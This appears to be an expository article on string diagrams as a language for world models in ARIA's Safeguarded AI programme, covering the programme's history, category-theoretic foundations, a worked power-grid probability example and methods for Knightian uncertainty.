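# String diagrams as a language for world models in guaranteed-safe AI

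## Why guaranteed-safe AI needs a modelling language, and what was proposed

String diagrams are drawings of boxes and wires that are also exact mathematical expressions. A box stands for a process, such as a pump or a weather forecast, and a wire stands for a type of thing that processes pass to one another, such as water or a temperature. When a wire runs from one box to the next, the second process takes in what the first puts out. When two boxes sit side by side with no wire between them, the processes run independently. String diagrams look much like flow charts, which have only the meaning their readers agree on, but they are backed by a branch of algebra, the theory of monoidal categories, whose laws determine when two drawings denote the same expression. Once someone has assigned a mathematical object to every wire and box (a table of probabilities for each box, for instance), the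 meaning of the whole drawing follows from the meanings of its parts.

Since 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has paid mathematicians to develop string diagrams and many other methods under a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed the programme. He wanted a language in which people and AI systems could describe how some part of the world works, precisely enough to prove a limit on the harm an AI system might do there.

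### A safety proof is about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. That evidence may be a formal proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. Where neither is available, the definition allows an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

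They object that ordinary testing can find problems but cannot rule them out. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Even a good record relies on hidden assumptions. A million miles of safe driving suggest that an autonomous car fails less than once in a million miles, but that figure no longer holds if people get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, as they may. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a probabilistic guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. No one can test infinitely many conditions, but a mathematical argument can cover them all, provided there is a mathematical object for it to be about.

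Some properties can be proved about the AI system alone, such as whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. But whether a controller causes a blackout in a city also depends on the city's power grid, so the proof needs a model of the grid, and its conclusion holds only where that model is accurate. Suppose the model assumes that demand rises by at most 5% in a minute, and someone proves that under this model the controller causes a blackout with probability below one in a million per year. If demand actually rises by 12% in a minute, the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees anything about the real grid.

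Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues try to narrow this gap by defining the world model so that it must cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate, allowing for more than the world will actually do. The proof cannot show that a model meets these requirements, so in the thesis Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the models, which act as the "root of trust" for everything proved from them. He also wants monitors to check, while the system runs, whether incoming data still fit the model.

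The definition doesn't specify a notation for the world model. String diagrams are one candidate, and the argument for using them depends on what the language has to do.

### What ARIA asked of the language

In Dalrymple's plan, powerful AI systems, which nobody has to trust, help write models and search for proofs. Each proof comes as a certificate, an answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. Mistakes in the search do little damage because this checker rejects them, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the model, since a flawless proof about an inaccurate model of the grid also passes.

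The modelling language must be readable by the people who audit the model and formal enough for a machine to check proofs about it. Conventional simulators are hard for auditors to read. The ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), the programme's public notebook, points out that a simulator's randomness is typically scattered across the code of many event handlers, whereas a formal model puts each probability distribution where a reviewer can read it.

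An ontology, in this field, is a list of the kinds of thing in the world and the relations they can have, such as substations, cables and power flows. The programme aims to find a meta-ontology, a framework in which others can write ontologies as they need them. Dalrymple did not want to write the ontology himself, and cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that designers should not build their own picture of the world into an AI system because the world's complexity has no end. Ordinary differential equations are one of Dalrymple's examples of a meta-ontology. A modeller can use them to describe a pendulum or an epidemic, though neither is built into the framework.

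Differential equations cover only some of what is wanted, though, and so does every other existing framework. The fullest list of requirements is in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for theory proposals dated 11 April that year. It names more than twenty kinds of model that the language should ideally express, from differential equations and Bayesian networks to Petri nets (networks in which tokens move between places as events occur) and large language models. Models of different kinds must also fit together. A lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a model of the power grid, to take an example from the thesis. ARIA distinguished three sorts of join:

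- one system switches between modes, such as normal running and emergency, with stated transitions between them;
- two systems exist at once and must agree on a shared boundary;
- the behaviour of one system sets the parameters of another.

ARIA also wanted a single model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. A grid operator may know how often transformers fail but have no basis for estimating the probability of sabotage. The uncertainty about sabotage is Knightian, meaning that several possibilities are open and nobody can put probabilities on them. A model that includes both kinds describes a class of probability distributions, and a system counts as correct only if the probability of harm stays below the agreed limit for every distribution in the class. ARIA suggested convex sets of probability measures as a baseline.

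Models also change, and few operators would keep their proofs up to date if adding a solar farm meant proving the safety of the whole grid again. ARIA asked for version control like that used by programmers, in which a change to one component leads to an equally limited change in the model of the whole system and in the certificates. It also asked that the language handle a neural network of a hundred million parameters without treating it as a black box.

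The programme's documents repeatedly draw a comparison with databases. In 1970 the computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed treating stored data as relations, essentially tables, with a small algebra of operations for selecting and combining them. The query language SQL grew out of that proposal, and the same few operations now serve both payrolls and airline bookings. Codd's model is a meta-ontology in Dalrymple's sense, because it contains only rules for describing things such as employees and flights, not the things themselves. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), from a two-day meeting in Birmingham that March, compares the hoped-for algebra of systems with Codd's algebra of relations. It also calls existing languages for "digital twins" (detailed computer models of real installations) inadequate even for expressing probabilistic models of real systems. The comparison makes the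 ambition clear but has little support as a forecast, since Codd's tables hold definite facts and the new language would have to describe uncertain dynamics. ARIA itself offered the parallel as the best case, and told applicants that a complete plan for reaching the goal did not have to exist yet.

### Where string diagrams came in

The mathematician John Baez (2025) writes in his post *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that a safety programme would hire category theorists because software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and yet easier to verify formally. The project draws on his work, but he chose not to take part. Matteo Capucci, an ARIA-funded researcher, replied under the post that much of the toolkit combines things that already exist, and that the novelty is mostly in doing all of it at once.

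String diagrams entered this plan as a research question in Appendix A of Dalrymple's thesis, an early list of problems drafted before a workshop in December 2023. The second item on the list is titled "Unified diagram languages". Category theorists had by then produced several notations that were similar but not interchangeable. Dalrymple lists, among others, hierarchical hypernets, Amar Hadzihasanovic's higher-dimensional rewriting, David Jaz Myers's string diagrams for double categories (structures with two kinds of arrow) and Jade Master's generalised Petri nets. He asks how they are related and whether someone could build a "big tent" for them. His model is Peter Landin's 1966 paper *The Next 700 Programming Languages*, which described a single framework for a whole family of programming languages. In this item, he does not pick one of the notations as the language for world models.

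The April call is just as open. It lists eleven themes that ARIA would welcome, starting with string diagrams and including Petri nets, probabilistic temporal logics and convex sets of probabilities. Hierarchical hypernets, which the thesis counts as a kind of string diagram, are listed separately at the end. ARIA added that the list was meant to encourage people in those areas and that other approaches were welcome. A month earlier, participants at the Birmingham meeting had moved towards a consensus that systems and specifications belong in two separate double categories. That consensus concerned the structure and left the notation open, though Myers had shown that string diagrams can be drawn for double categories.

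ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, and four of the descriptions mention diagrams.

| Project lead | What the diagrams are for | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabio Zanasi, University College London | Complete sets of rules for string diagrams of probabilistic processes, then methods for analysing probabilistic graphical models piece by piece | Closed |
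| Paweł Sobociński, Tallinn University of Technology | A graphical specification language that joins diagrams for probability with diagrams for first-order logic | Active |
| Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell | Diagrammatic reasoning about probabilistic programs, alongside a logic for randomised and concurrent programs | Closed |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn University of Technology | A diagrammatic syntax for Petri nets whose places and events change when the system changes mode | Active |

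In Zanasi's project, "complete" means that every true equation between diagrams follows from the rules. The other eighteen projects work on subjects such as type theories, metrics, temporal logics and certificates for neural networks. Some of them may well use string diagrams in their work, but fewer than one team in five declared diagrams as a subject.

### The programme after November 2025

Dalrymple had planned to award £18 million to one organisation to train specialised AI systems to use the new language, but he dropped the award shortly before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), posted on 28 November, he explained that each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the skills he had planned to pay for would soon arrive by default. ARIA would instead broaden the toolkit to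 cover the verification of software and hardware as well as the control of physical systems.

A week earlier, Baez had described a narrowing on the theory side. He wrote in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had cut all but a few teams off from the main project, and that the excluded teams "can now do whatever they want". Three strands remained: a software core for programming with categorical concepts, which Hadzihasanovic was helping to build; Myers's double operadic theory of systems, a general account of how to build systems from smaller parts; and example applications. The account is second-hand, and Baez apologised in advance for errors. It also seems slightly at odds with ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list of August 2026, which marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. Both can be right if most teams kept their grants but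 were no longer part of the common design.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, later became its director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis, of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million into the toolkit and gives up on early international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind such safeguards. The mathematical aim has barely changed. She still wants a meta-ontology with room for both probability and Knightian uncertainty, and still invokes Codd, though she now expects AI agents to be the heaviest users. Her bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" is partly an endorsement of string diagrams. But she counts any collection of objects related under specific rules as a diagram, including graphs, electronic circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees of computer programs, so someone could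 share her bet without using string diagrams at all.

Meanwhile, the money for applications has gone to cybersecurity. By November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page had announced eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The call open in December, on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding pages, is for machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions, so these proofs are also relative to a model. That model is probably easier to get right than a model of a power grid, because a program's code is already a formal object.

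Work on the physical world continues on a smaller scale. The September article in the ARIA SgAI Notebook presents stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, a formalism the programme is investing in. The tokens in these nets carry data that change over time, and one worked example tracks eight trucks with 19 data fields each. Exhaustive checks on such nets require a finite number of states, and the article describes formal guarantees for models with continuous and random behaviour as an open research problem.

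The most direct descendant of string diagrams is alifib, a programming language and proof assistant presented in the ARIA SgAI Notebook in August 2026. Hadzihasanovic leads its development. An alifib program is a diagram, and each run of it is another diagram, one dimension higher, which users can store and inspect. A person or an AI agent proposes each step, and a small kernel accepts or rejects it. Dalrymple proposed the same division between untrusted search and trusted checking for safety certificates. The published examples come from arithmetic, rewriting systems and higher category theory.

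The programme has yet to produce the definition of its language. In its 2024 call, it promised a single reference document, as long as a dissertation, for everyone else in the programme to build on. Baez reported that Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci and others were to write it, at about 300 pages, by September 2026. In May, Ammann still listed a reference definition among the aims, and in late September ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the document as the "intended output". No published version had come to light by early December. Some of the ideas appear in a shorter 2025 paper by Myers and Libkind, *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. Nachmany (2026) took up that paper in an August 2026 seminar talk, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*.

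## How to draw a world model and compute with it

The mathematics behind string diagrams is decades old, and it is enough for a small world model. One example is a power grid with a backup generator. A sensor measures demand, a controller uses the reading to decide whether to start the generator, and the grid runs short of power if demand is high while the generator is off. Modelling this system takes five steps.

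1. **Choose the wires.** This grid needs five types of wire: demand (high or low), reading (high or low), command (start or wait), generator status (on or off) and outcome (shortfall or none).
2. **Choose the boxes.** Each box has fixed inputs and outputs. Demand has no input and puts out a level of demand. Sensor turns demand into a reading, Controller turns a reading into a command, and Generator turns a command into a status. Grid takes in demand and status and puts out the outcome.
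3. **Connect them.** An output can only feed an input of the same type, so nobody can plug the generator's status into the sensor by mistake.
4. **Assign semantics.** Give every box a mathematical object that fits its wires, in this case a table with the probability of each output for each input.
5. **Calculate.** Combine the tables in the way the drawing combines the boxes.

```
             ┌─────────────────────────────────────────────┐
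[Demand] ────●                                          [Grid] ── outcome
             └── [Sensor] ── [Controller] ── [Generator] ──┘
```

The demand wire splits at the dot, so the same demand reaches both the sensor and the grid. An AI system would take the place of the Controller box, and the other boxes model the world around it.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, separate the drawing from its semantics. They define a model as a structure (everything one can draw with the chosen wires and boxes), a category that supplies the mathematical objects, and a functor, which maps drawings to objects and preserves how the parts are joined. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use nearly the same definition to explain neural networks. This separation lets a single drawing have several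 semantics. For example, the drawing above gives the chance of a shortfall when interpreted with tables of probabilities, or just whether a shortfall can happen when the tables record only which outputs are possible.

### Joining boxes in sequence and in parallel

Boxes combine in two ways. Written g ∘ f, composition in sequence feeds the output of f into g. Written f ⊗ g, composition in parallel puts f and g side by side. For probabilities over finitely many values, Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, gives the two operations as

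(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x)

(f ⊗ g)(x, y | a, b) = f(x | a) g(y | b)

The formula for boxes in sequence is matrix multiplication. It adds up the probabilities of reaching z through each intermediate value y. The formula for parallel boxes multiplies their probabilities, because the boxes run independently.

A monoidal category is a collection of types and processes with both operations, subject to a few laws. Most of them are bookkeeping: bracketing makes no difference, and neither does a plain wire, which stands for the process that does nothing. The interchange law ties the two operations together:

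(g ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ h) = (g ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ h)

Suppose two towns each have a sensor followed by a generator that starts on a high reading. Let f and h be the sensors, and g and k the generators. On the left, we connect each town's sensor to its generator and then put the towns side by side, while on the right, we run both sensors and then both generators. Both sides are drawn as the same two rows of two boxes. If some of the boxes are plain wires, the law reduces to the rule that it doesn't matter which of two unconnected boxes runs first.

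The law also reduces computation. With twenty towns, the right-hand side requires tables with about a million rows and a million columns, while the left-hand side requires only tables with four entries each. However, the law fails in some semantics, including some that represent unknown probabilities.

### Why the layout of a drawing does not matter

Someone who redraws a model to make it easier to read needs to know that its meaning has not changed. André Joyal and Ross Street proved the relevant theorem around 1990. As Selinger (2009) states it in *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories*, an equation between two expressions follows from the laws of monoidal categories if and only if the drawing of one can be deformed into the drawing of the other on the page, without crossing wires or detaching them from the edge.

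So stretching a wire or sliding a box never changes the meaning, whatever the semantics. Conversely, whenever an equation follows from the laws alone, some rearrangement of the drawing proves it. The theorem does not cover equalities that depend on particular numbers. For example, two different grids can have the same probability of a shortfall even though no rearrangement turns one drawing into the other. Selinger notes that the proof only covers deformations in which every wire runs from left to right throughout, but he conjectures that the result holds without that condition.

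His survey matches other kinds of drawing to other kinds of category. The five results below are Joyal and Street's, and some have minor technical conditions.

| Kind of category | What the drawing may contain | When two drawings are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Monoidal | Boxes, and wires that never cross | One slides into the other on the flat page |
| Braided | Crossings in which one wire passes over another | One deforms into the other in three dimensions |
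| Balanced | Flat ribbons, which can also twist | As for braided, with the twists preserved |
| Symmetric | Crossings with no over or under | They have the same boxes, connected in the same way |
| Autonomous | Wires that turn back | One slides into the other on the flat page, without rotating any box |

The power grid needs the symmetric kind, since crossing two wires on paper has no effect. An auditor can then rearrange a drawing freely as long as every connection stays the same. Selinger remarks that we could even define a monoidal category by the theorem and never memorise the laws. The laws are still better for checking whether a proposed semantics is allowed, because there are only finitely many of them.

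Bob Coecke did much to bring these drawings into applied use. In 2004, he and Samson Abramsky reformulated parts of quantum theory in this style. In their textbook *Picturing Quantum Processes* (2017), Coecke and Aleks Kissinger work with "process theories". A process theory consists of types of system and processes between them, and wiring its processes together always gives another process in the theory. Quantum physics and probability tables are both examples. Brendan Fong and David Spivak's textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) took related methods to a wider audience, with chapters on databases, engineering design, signal flow and electric circuits.

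### Copying and discarding

Monoidal categories in general have no operation for splitting a wire, so the dot that splits one in the drawing of the grid needs extra structure. Fritz defines a Markov category as a symmetric monoidal category in which every wire has a copy operation and a discard operation. Cho and Jacobs had already used the same structure in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (2017), under the name "affine CD-category", where CD stands for copy and discard. The two operations obey the laws one would expect, for example that copying a value and discarding one of the copies changes nothing, and that the two copies are interchangeable.

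Another law is that running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. For probability tables, this means the probabilities for each input must add up to one. The law lets a modeller erase everything downstream of the quantity they are asking about. To find out how often the sensor reads high, for example, they can delete Controller, Generator and Grid from the drawing.

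Copying has no such law. Suppose that when demand is high, the sensor reads high with probability 0.9. If an engineer copies the reading to two screens, the screens always agree, and they show high with probability 0.9 and low with probability 0.1. If the engineer instead copies the demand to two independent sensors, both read high with probability 0.81, both read low with probability 0.01, and they disagree with probability 0.18. Fritz calls a process deterministic when the two arrangements are equal. Controller and Grid are deterministic, but Sensor is not.

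Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) point out in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* that an ordinary formula such as f(g(x), g(x), y) can mean either running g once and copying the result or running g twice, whereas the two string diagrams look different. In their example, the choice affects only how much computation is needed. When g is random, it can also change the answer.

### The chance of a shortfall

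Demand is high with probability 0.2. The sensor reads high with probability 0.9 when demand is high and 0.1 when it is low. The controller starts the generator on a high reading, and the generator fails to start with probability 0.05. Composing Sensor, Controller and Generator in sequence gives a single table from demand to generator status:

| Demand | Generator on | Generator off |
|---|---|---|
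| High | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 |
| Low | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 |

A shortfall requires high demand and a generator that is off, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.029.

If the modeller leaves out the dot and draws two separate Demand boxes, one feeding the sensor and one feeding the grid, every connection still has the right type and every table is still correct, but the generator now responds to a demand that is independent of the demand on the grid. The generator is off with probability 0.753, so the chance of a shortfall comes out as 0.2 × 0.753 = 0.1506, more than five times too high. The same mistake can also make a system look too safe. If two pumps share a power supply that fails one time in a hundred, both stop together one time in a hundred. If the drawing shows two independent supplies, the figure becomes one in ten thousand, and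 only someone who knows the pumps can catch the error.

A correct drawing is easy to revise. Switching to a better generator, which fails with probability 0.02, changes only one table and lowers the chance of a shortfall to 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.0236. Even a perfect generator would leave it at 0.02, because the sensor misses high demand one time in ten. Keeping the old generator, adding a second independent sensor and starting the generator if either sensor reads high would help more, lowering the chance to 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0119. A second screen showing the old sensor's reading would leave it at the original 0.029.

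All these figures are for a single period. Over ten independent periods, the chance of at least one shortfall in the original system is 1 − 0.971¹⁰, or about 25.5%. A limit on the probability of harm therefore means little without a time horizon, and the model has to cover that horizon.

Real periods are rarely independent, since a heatwave can keep demand high for days. To represent this, the modeller adds a wire that carries the state of the system from each period to the next. In the extreme case, demand takes one value at the start and keeps it for all ten periods, while the sensor and generator still err independently in each period. The chance of at least one shortfall is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.855¹⁰), or about 15.8%. The expected number of shortfalls is 0.29 whether or not demand persists, but when it does, the shortfalls are concentrated in the runs where demand is high.

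### The same grid as a Bayesian network and as a program

We can calculate 0.029 without string diagrams. The obvious alternative is a Bayesian network, a graph with a node for each uncertain quantity, a table at each node, and arrows into each node from the quantities it directly depends on. Jacobs and Zanasi (2018) compare the two notations in *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning*. In a network, two arrows leaving the Demand node imply that its value is copied and sent to two places, while a string diagram has to show the copying explicitly.

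The network has an advantage here because demand is a single node, which a modeller is unlikely to draw twice by accident. Networks also make it easy to see which quantities are independent given others, and mature software can update them on evidence. If the sensor reads high, for example, the probability that demand is high rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. String diagrams also allow this reversal, from reading back to demand, but Cho and Jacobs warn that with continuous quantities the reversed process may not exist or may not be computable.

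String diagrams are the better notation for unfinished pieces of a model. The chain from Sensor to Generator is a valid diagram with an open input, even if nobody has assigned a probability to high demand. An engineer can later replace any box with a diagram that has the same inputs and outputs. Tull and colleagues use this freedom to represent interventions by "diagram surgery". If we cut the wire from Controller to Generator and attach a box that always commands a start, the chance of a shortfall becomes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

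A stricter notation can also expose an ambiguity. Jacobs and Zanasi take a published example in which someone is 70% sure of having heard a burglar alarm. The published calculation finds the probability of a burglary given a sounding alarm and given a silent one, then averages the two with weights 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.693. Jacobs and Zanasi argue for weighting the evidence first and then updating, which gives 0.023. The first procedure is known as Jeffrey's rule and the second as Pearl's rule, and both have defenders elsewhere. Both use the same graph, so the graph doesn't show which one a modeller intended, but their formal expressions differ.

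A probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with random choices in it, is shorter than either drawing. Here `flip(p)` is true with probability p:

```
demand    = flip(0.2)
reading   = flip(0.9) if demand else flip(0.1)
on        = reading and flip(0.95)
shortfall = demand and not on
```

Using the name `demand` twice copies its value. Writing `flip(0.2)` in the last line instead would reproduce the error that gave 0.1506, which a reviewer could easily miss in a long program. Programs are much more convenient for loops, arithmetic and large amounts of data, and ten periods with persistent demand would take only a few more lines. The simplest way to get an answer is to run the program many times, though estimating 0.029 to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes roughly 108,000 runs.

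These notations can also be used together. Jacobs and Zanasi evaluate their diagrams with EfProb, a software library for such calculations. Fritz uses string diagrams throughout his paper and calls them "very convenient", but does not count them as a central selling point. He thinks the main gain is the generality and clarity of the categorical treatment, whichever notation one uses.

### Whether novices can learn the notation

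To read these models, auditors will have to learn the notation, and many of them will not be mathematicians. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from a quantum theory course for British students aged 16 to 18, described in *Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025). The course taught a form of quantum theory that consists entirely of diagrams, built mainly from "spiders", which are coloured dots with any number of legs. For instance, two connected spiders of the same colour fuse into one, and if two spiders of different colours share two legs, both of those legs disappear. With these and a few other rules, students can simplify quantum circuits without matrices or complex numbers.

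The course ran online in the summer of 2023, with 16 hours of training over eight weeks. The team recruited 75 volunteers and analysed the results of 54, most of whom reported knowing little or nothing about quantum theory beforehand. *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same study, describes the 54 as a random selection from 734 volunteers, whereas the fuller paper describes the sampling as purposive, meaning that the researchers chose participants to suit the study. After the course, the students had three weeks to complete a take-home exam, which was adapted from past papers of an Oxford postgraduate course and came with a table of the diagram rules.

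Both papers report that 82% of students passed and 48% earned a distinction. Those percentages exclude students who failed a two-part screening question that essentially asked them to reproduce two definitions from the course. Of all 54 students, 36 (67%) reached the pass mark of 50 out of 100, including 20 (37%) who earned a distinction. The average mark was 57.9, with a wide spread, and 15 students scored below 40.

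These results are still impressive for teenagers answering postgraduate questions. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that diagrams were easier to learn than matrices would have been with the same tutoring. It also had no test before the course. If the 21 missing volunteers were those who struggled, the averages are too high. Coecke and Kissinger, who had developed and taught the method, marked the exams, and a third author helped where their marks differed by more than nine points. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that employed many of the authors, paid for the study.

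The students also learned quantum theory, not probability or engineering. About 80% counted the lesson on wires and boxes among those they understood best, which is encouraging for the notation. But 42.5% chose the third exam question as the hardest, and one student complained that it was about concepts "rather than the manipulation of the diagrams". Auditing a world model is closer to that kind of question, because an auditor who can rewrite the grid diagram correctly still has to notice that someone has drawn the demand twice.

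## How to represent unknown probabilities and alternative courses of events

The shortfall probability of 0.029 for the grid with a backup generator assumes that the sensor is known to miss high demand exactly one time in ten. Suppose the manufacturer can only promise that this probability, m, is between 0.05 and 0.2. The probability of a shortfall is 0.2 × (m + (1 − m) × 0.05), so it ranges from 0.0195 to 0.048. The single-number model met a limit of 0.03, but nobody can now guarantee that limit, because it holds only if m is at most about 0.105.

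A modeller can write down such a quantity as a single probability, a set of possibilities or a range. A single probability gives a definite answer that may be wrong. A set of possibilities (the sensor may miss or it may not) is hard to get wrong, but it shows only that a shortfall can happen. A range is more precise than a set of possibilities but less precise than a single probability. Averaging over the range, with every value of m equally likely, gives 0.034, but that is a single probability again, and the modeller has made up the equal weights. ARIA wanted models that combine ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, but the Knightian part disrupts the algebra behind the diagrams.

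### How sets of distributions break the interchange law

The usual way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty is to replace each probability distribution with a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. This works well for the sensor on its own, but problems arise when boxes are placed side by side.

When convex sets of probability distributions are composed in the standard way, a later choice may depend on earlier outcomes. This makes order matter when, for example, a fair coin toss is combined with a Knightian choice of heads or tails. If the coin is tossed first, the choice may always match it, always differ from it or do anything in between, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. If the choice is made first, the probability is exactly one half, because the coin is equally likely to land either way. The string diagram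 for this example has two boxes with no wire between them, and the interchange law requires both orders to give the same result. Since the results differ with convex sets, the diagram has no single meaning.

Each answer fits some real situations. Making the choice second is like a saboteur reading the sensor before picking a target, and making it first is like a flaw being built in at the factory. A good notation would require the modeller to specify the order.

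Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that the problem goes beyond convex sets. They start from two requirements. First, the order of unconnected steps must not matter, and a step whose result nobody uses can be dropped. Second, if both branches of an if-then-else begin with the same step, that step can move in front of the branching. Then they compare two programs that output red, green or blue:

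- In the first program, a fair coin selects between "red or green" and "red or blue", and one Knightian choice settles both pairs. The result is red for certain, an even chance of green and blue, or a mixture of these.
- In the second program, each pair has its own Knightian choice, so an even chance of red and green is possible too.

The programs describe different sets of distributions. Yet the two requirements allow the first program to be turned into the second by moving its choice into both branches, renaming it in one of them, adding an unused choice to each branch and moving the choices out again. Any semantics that meets both requirements and leaves the choices anonymous must therefore treat the programs as equal.

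A known argument, which they repeat, goes further. Write c(t, u) for a fair coin that picks t or u, and k(t, u) for a Knightian choice between them. It seems natural that swapping the two options should make no difference to either. But then

k(t, u) = c(k(t, u), k(t, u)) = c(k(t, u), k(u, t)) = k(c(t, u), c(u, t)) = k(c(t, u), c(t, u)) = c(t, u).

The first and last steps hold because choosing between two identical things changes nothing. The second and fourth swap options, and the third applies the interchange law. Together, the steps imply that not knowing the odds is the same as having even odds, but the concept of Knightian uncertainty was meant to distinguish the two.

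### Giving each unknown a name

Liell-Cock and Staton's remedy is to label the Knightian choices. It works as follows.

1. Give every Knightian choice a name, such as "calibration" for the sensor's unknown accuracy.
2. Treat a process as a family of ordinary probability tables, with one table for each way of settling its named choices. A process with k two-way choices has 2ᵏ tables.
3. To join two processes, pool their names, keeping the names of one distinct from those of the other. Then combine the tables in the ordinary way for each way of settling the pooled names.
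4. Record the names as the process's grade, a label that belongs to its type along with its inputs and outputs.
5. To read off the final answer, take all weighted averages of the distributions in the family.

In the grid example, "calibration" selects m = 0.05 or m = 0.2. The two models give 0.0195 and 0.048, and their averages cover the range in between. In the coin example, the chance of a match is one half whichever way the named choice goes, and the order no longer matters. A modeller who wants the answer "anything from 0 to 1" must use two names, one for each way the coin can fall.

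The interchange law now holds because each member of the family is an ordinary probability model. Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that their bounds are never wider than those from composing convex sets, and are sometimes narrower. In the example with the colours, composing convex sets gives the larger set because it does not record that one choice settled both branches. A second theorem shows that simplifying the theory by adding equations would either equate different convex sets or violate one of the two requirements.

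The drawback is that we have to keep track of names. Two copies of the same component need different names unless they share an unknown, and even swapping the options of a choice is a relabelling that we have to record. This last rule blocks the argument that an unknown choice is equivalent to a fair coin flip.

Whether a system meets its limit can depend on whether two of its components share an unknown. Suppose the grid has two sensors and starts the generator if either reads high. The chance of a shortfall is 0.01 + 0.19q, where q is the chance that both sensors miss high demand. Their reliability depends on the weather, to which nobody can assign probabilities. One sensor misses with probability 0.2 in hot weather and 0.05 in cold, and the other with probability 0.05 in hot weather and 0.2 in cold.

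| How the model treats the weather | Chance that both sensors miss | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One named choice, copied to both sensors | 0.01 | 0.0119 |
| A separate named choice for each sensor | 0.0025 to 0.04 | 0.0105 to 0.0176 |

With a limit of 0.015, only the first model passes. Using separate names where one would do is a safe mistake, because the larger family includes every case in which the choices agree. But sharing a name between separate unknowns can make a system look safer than it is. If both sensors are at their worst in the same weather, the worst case in this calculation is the same with shared or separate names.

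A choice between a hot day and a cold day also leaves out mild days, which are not weighted averages of the two. If mild weather gives both sensors a miss rate of 0.125, the chance of a shortfall is 0.0130, which is outside the first model's answer. The modeller therefore has to add a mild day as a third option.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, turn the theory into IMP, a small programming language embedded in Haskell. The compiler tracks the names and rejects a program that uses one name twice along the same course of events, because the repeat could mean either reusing a result or drawing again. In one example, a robot must make two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP evaluates the four combinations of these extremes and bounds the probability of reaching the goal between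 0.36 and 0.81.

Forty unknowns would require about a trillion combinations. Finding exact bounds is #P-hard in general, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so a fast method for every case is very unlikely. IMP offers two shortcuts. Interval arithmetic needs a single pass, and its bounds always contain the true range, but they can be far too wide. For example, when red scores 0, green 10 and blue −10, the first colour program has an expected score of exactly 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 5. Gradient descent, which searches for the worst case by small improvements, is also fast but can stop before finding it. Interval arithmetic is better for a safety proof because it can only overestimate the risk.

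### Drawing the unknowns as wires

*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) draws the grade as wires in the diagram. Besides its inputs on the left and outputs on the right, a box can have grading wires that enter from below, one for each Knightian choice it uses. A box with *a* grading wires stands for a list of 2ᵃ probability tables. When two boxes are placed side by side, their grading wires are too. An auditor can see at a glance which parts of a model depend on something unknown.

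Sarkis and Zanasi's language has no names for Knightian choices. Every choice is a fresh one and can be shared only by splitting its output wire, as the demand wire splits in the grid. This is equivalent to naming the choice when two sensors both run, but not when a program branches. Sarkis and Zanasi draw an if-then-else as a circuit that computes both branches and then selects one result, so the unknowns of both branches count towards the grade. Moving a shared step in front of the branching therefore changes the number of grading wires, which violates Liell-Cock and Staton's second requirement.

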